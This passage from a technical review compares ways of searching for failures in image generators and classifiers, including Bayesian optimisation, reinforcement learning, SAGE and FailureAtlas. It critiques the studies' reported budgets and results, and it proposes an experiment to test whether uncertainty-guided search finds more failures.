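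Both studies used the same number of labels for guided and random sampling, so the comparisons are fair. But they measured how precisely each method estimated the average loss, not how many failures or failure regions it found. A method can estimate that average well without revealing what the failures have in common.

### Choosing the next test with a surrogate

Bayesian optimisation is designed to find the input with the highest value of some score, using as few tests as possible. For a tester, the score is how badly the model fails. The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. After tests with scores $y$, its prediction $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for a new input $x$ are

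$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_x .$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between the tested inputs, $k_x$ contains their similarities to $x$, and $s^2$ is the noise in the scores. The variance is small near inputs the tester has tried and large elsewhere. A common rule is to test next the input that maximises

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x) .$$

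The constant $\kappa$ sets how much weight the surrogate's uncertainty gets.

For example, suppose severity is on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the tester has found one failure, with a severity of 2 and no noise. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to this failure has a predicted severity of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. One with a similarity of 0.1 has a predicted severity of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.99. With $\kappa = 1$, the totals are 2.24 and 1.19, so the tester picks the candidate close to the known failure. With $\kappa = 3$, they are 3.11 and 3.18, so the tester picks the distant one.

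Another rule, expected improvement, asks by how much a candidate is likely to exceed the worst failure so far, $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. It gives 0.09 for the near candidate and 0.01 for the distant one.

Both rules look for the single worst input, but a tester usually wants to map every region where the severity exceeds a margin $\epsilon$. The tester can instead maximise $\kappa\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - \epsilon|$, which picks inputs that the surrogate cannot confidently classify as failures or non-failures. These inputs tend to lie along the edges of failure regions.

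The assumption that similar inputs have similar scores is harder to satisfy for prompts. Chen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often draws a pink tomato as red, although it can draw a purple one. A surrogate that treats pink and purple as similar would predict the model's success with pink from its success with purple. When prompts vary in many independent attributes, most untested prompts also have no close neighbours among the tested ones, so the surrogate has little data for predicting their scores.

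Sagar and colleagues tried Bayesian optimisation and report that it got stuck around local optima in larger search spaces. They illustrate this with a plot but don't give a count of failures. Their version switched at random between three standard rules, and they say it works poorly with discrete choices such as words unless it is modified.

They present this result as a comparison with "uncertainty-based methods", right after remarking that Stable Diffusion's epistemic uncertainty is impractical to measure. But Bayesian optimisation uses the surrogate's uncertainty, not Stable Diffusion's, so its failure is no evidence about whether Stable Diffusion's own uncertainty would have guided the search well.

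Bayesian optimisation may still work for large generators. *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* (2025) uses example outputs to build a search space with only a few dimensions, where each point represents a blend of the examples. Standard optimisers worked well in this space. The study doesn't cover the search for failures, and a tester using its method would find only failures that lie among blends of the chosen examples.

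### Learning from rewards

Sagar and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually learns to prefer those that bring higher rewards. For Stable Diffusion v1-4, the agent received a prompt template and chose an attribute, a profession and a place to fill it. People rated the resulting picture for bias and quality, and the reward was the product of the two ratings.

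A neural network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. In the standard form of the method, every reward $r$ moves this estimate a little:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big] .$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the weight of future rewards. If the current value is 2, the reward is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and future rewards don't count, the new value is 2.8. The agent handles uncertainty only by choosing some actions at random. At first all its choices are random, and by the end of training 60 percent still are.

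The reward is the product of the bias and quality ratings, and Sagar and colleagues describe 10 as the highest rating for both. If 10 means the best quality, the reward is largest for heavily biased, high-quality pictures, although the stated aim was to find biased, low-quality ones.

They compared the agent with random search and with simple rules, such as staying with one input until it produces five successes in a row. The third column of the table gives the highest count that any of these rules achieved.

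| Model under test | Random search | Best simple rule | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image classifier) | 33 | 44 | 499 |
| ResNet-50 (image classifier) | 22 | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNetV2 (image classifier) | 13 | 22 | 109 |
| BART (text summariser) | 35 | 42 | 109 |
| T5 (text summariser) | 33 | 35 | 83 |
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 31 | 28 | 85 |

The failure counts give the agent a large lead, but they are hard to reconcile with equal search budgets. According to Sagar and colleagues' accuracy figures, AlexNet gets 43 percent of test photographs wrong before any are rotated or darkened, so a random search should need only about 76 photographs to find 33 failures. Their comparison of running times used a thousand steps, and a thousand photographs should contain about 435 failures for AlexNet and 191 for ResNet-50. The agent found 499 and 153. Perhaps they counted only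 some kinds of failure, or gave the methods different numbers of steps. They don't state a budget for the counts, so the result of 85 failures against 31 on Stable Diffusion doesn't establish that the agent finds more failures for the same effort.

The number of failures also doesn't show how many regions the agent found. The agent's choices had an entropy of 3.65 for Stable Diffusion, compared with 4.32 for random search. Sagar and colleagues interpret the lower value as greater certainty about the discovery. If the unit is bits, 3.65 corresponds to about 13 equally common choices and 4.32 to about 20. The agent concentrated on fewer choices, which helps confirm a failure region but not discover others.

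Sagar and colleagues had 567 possible prompts and collected 1,000 ratings, enough to cover every prompt at least once, so they did not need a clever search. Learning which combinations to try becomes worthwhile in much larger spaces. They also ran the method with up to 15,625 actions, but that test measured computing time.

The most useful result came after the search, when Sagar and colleagues reduced Stable Diffusion's bias towards men in the region the agent had singled out. They collected pictures for that region from DALL-E 3, another generator, asking explicitly for equal numbers of men and women, and trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion on them. The ratio of men to women fell from 1.65 to 1.16, and the number of pictures in which people couldn't tell the person's gender fell by 43 percent. The worst region was then a "distinct" "scientist" in a "corporate office", so an engineer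 would have to repeat the process.

A follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), widened the search by having GPT-4o write the templates, which raised the number of different words in them from 61 to 1,310. GPT-4o also rated the pictures. To keep the number of combinations manageable, Sagar and colleagues dropped every word whose total reward across combinations was below average. This can discard a word that causes severe failures in one combination and none in the others.

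### Searching against a judge

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a method that searches over both prompts and starting noise. Image classifiers check whether the requested object appears, and the search changes the prompt or the noise to make it disappear. A language model suggests the words so that prompts stay readable. SAGE uses gradients, so it needs access to the generator's weights. It doesn't estimate how uncertain the generator is.

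SAGE found four types of failure. Some natural prompts reliably produce incorrect pictures. For example, 96 percent of the pictures generated from "A photo of a cat tracking bears" had no cat. Some regions of the starting noise lead to distorted pictures whatever the prompt, and other noise gives realistic pictures of the wrong thing. Adding a single artificial token to a prompt can also replace its whole subject.

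At first, most of the supposed failures were mistakes by the classifiers, which had overlooked an object that was there. Liu and colleagues responded by combining several classifiers, including one trained only on outlines. In a human check, more than 80 percent of the failures found by the new version were really the generator's. The classifiers' mistakes caused the same problem as mislabelled film reviews did in active testing. Any search that rewards bad verdicts will also turn up mistaken ones, and a more intensive search will turn up more of them.

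### Mapping 247,000 error slices

Chen and colleagues searched more exhaustively. Their method, FailureAtlas, looks for Stable Diffusion 1.5's errors among combinations of 758 entities, such as "dog", and 437 attributes, such as "jumping" or "made of wood". It generates 25 pictures for each combination and has a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about them. If fewer than 80 percent of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as an error slice.

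The search starts with single entities, then adds one attribute and finally a second. If "dog" already fails, the search skips "jumping dog" and every other combination that includes "dog". This pruning removed about 96 percent of the combinations with two attributes. Each slice is defined by at most three terms, which also serve as its description.

| Combination | Tested | Error slices | Share |
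|---|---|---|---|
| Entity alone | 758 | 162 | 21% |
| Entity and one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 84% |
| Entity and two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 44% |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 | 56% |

A surrogate model predicts the success rate of each combination from the text representations of the entity and attributes, and learns from the results as they come in. Combinations with the lowest predicted success are tested first. Among combinations with two attributes, finding the first 10,000 error slices took about 12,500 tests. On average, 44 percent of these combinations are error slices, so a random order would have needed about 22,700 tests. The surrogate therefore made the search about 1.8 times as fast. A perfect surrogate would still have needed 10,000 tests, which is only 2.3 times as fast as a random order.

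This comparison measures how many failures guided and unguided search find on the same model and the same candidates. However, only the predicted failure rate guides the search. The surrogate has no uncertainty term, so the result doesn't show whether prioritizing poorly explored combinations would find more failures.

The number of error slices depends heavily on the judge. Its answers agreed with people's for 96 percent of entities but only about 85 percent of attributes. If the generator always drew an attribute correctly but the judge independently misread 16 percent of the pictures, the combination would still fall below the 80 percent threshold about one time in five. Many of the 247,430 slices are also similar to one another, and there are too many for an engineer to read.

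Chen and colleagues then checked how often the failed entities and attributes appear in one million captions sampled from the training data. They were rarer on average than those the model handled well, which supports the idea that models err where they lack knowledge. Some, such as "badminton" and "sensor", failed despite being fairly common.

The whole map took about 11 million pictures. At two seconds each, generating them takes roughly 6,100 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at $4 per hour, not counting the computation for the judge. Training one additional Stable Diffusion denoiser from scratch would take about 25 times as many GPU-hours. For a model of this kind, testing hundreds of thousands of combinations directly is therefore much cheaper than training an ensemble that might suggest which ones to test.

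### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares a search guided by a generator's own epistemic uncertainty with an unguided search on an equal budget. The table shows the closest comparisons.

| Study | What guided the search | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues, Bayesian network | the model's own entropy | more precise estimate of the average loss |
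| Kossen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | the model's own entropy | less precise estimate |
| Berrada and colleagues | a surrogate's expected loss | error of the estimate 32% lower |
| Sagar and colleagues | rewards from earlier tests | 85 failures instead of 31, with unclear budgets |
| Chen and colleagues | a surrogate's predicted failure rate | about 1.8 times as many failures per test |

The missing experiment would not be very expensive. A researcher could take 20,000 prompts from a list like that of Chen and colleagues, generate 25 pictures for each with Stable Diffusion and have a judge score them all, with people checking a sample. At two seconds per picture, this takes about 280 GPU-hours. Every search method could then run against the stored results, with no need to generate anything twice. The methods to compare would be:

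- a random order
- the prompts with the highest model uncertainty first, using a score such as EMoE
- the prompts with the highest failure rate predicted by a surrogate first
- the same surrogate with its own uncertainty added, as in Bayesian optimisation
- the same surrogate with the EMoE score as an extra input

The last method matters most because a surrogate quickly learns which kinds of prompt fail. The model's uncertainty is worth computing only if it adds to the surrogate's predictions. Each method's budget should include the time spent scoring prompts it never tests. The researcher should also count distinct failure regions, each confirmed with new starting noise, so that a method gets no extra credit for finding the same weakness repeatedly.

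The samples have to be large. On ordinary captions, the earlier estimate for EMoE was 113 failures per 1,000 pictures from the most uncertain quarter, compared with 100 per 1,000 in a random sample. The difference between two samples of 1,000 pictures would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 failures. Reliably detecting an advantage of 13 per 1,000 would take about 9,000 independently chosen prompts per method, each with one picture.

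Stored results can show which method finds more failures, but not why. To find out why, the researcher could train a small ensemble of image generators after removing most of the pictures for 50 classes and swapping the labels of another 50. All the members would have too few pictures to learn the first 50 classes well, and all would learn the same mistakes about the second 50. If the tester's argument is right, a search guided by disagreement should reach the classes with missing pictures early but do no better than random search at finding the swapped ones. A surrogate that learns from verdicts could find both.
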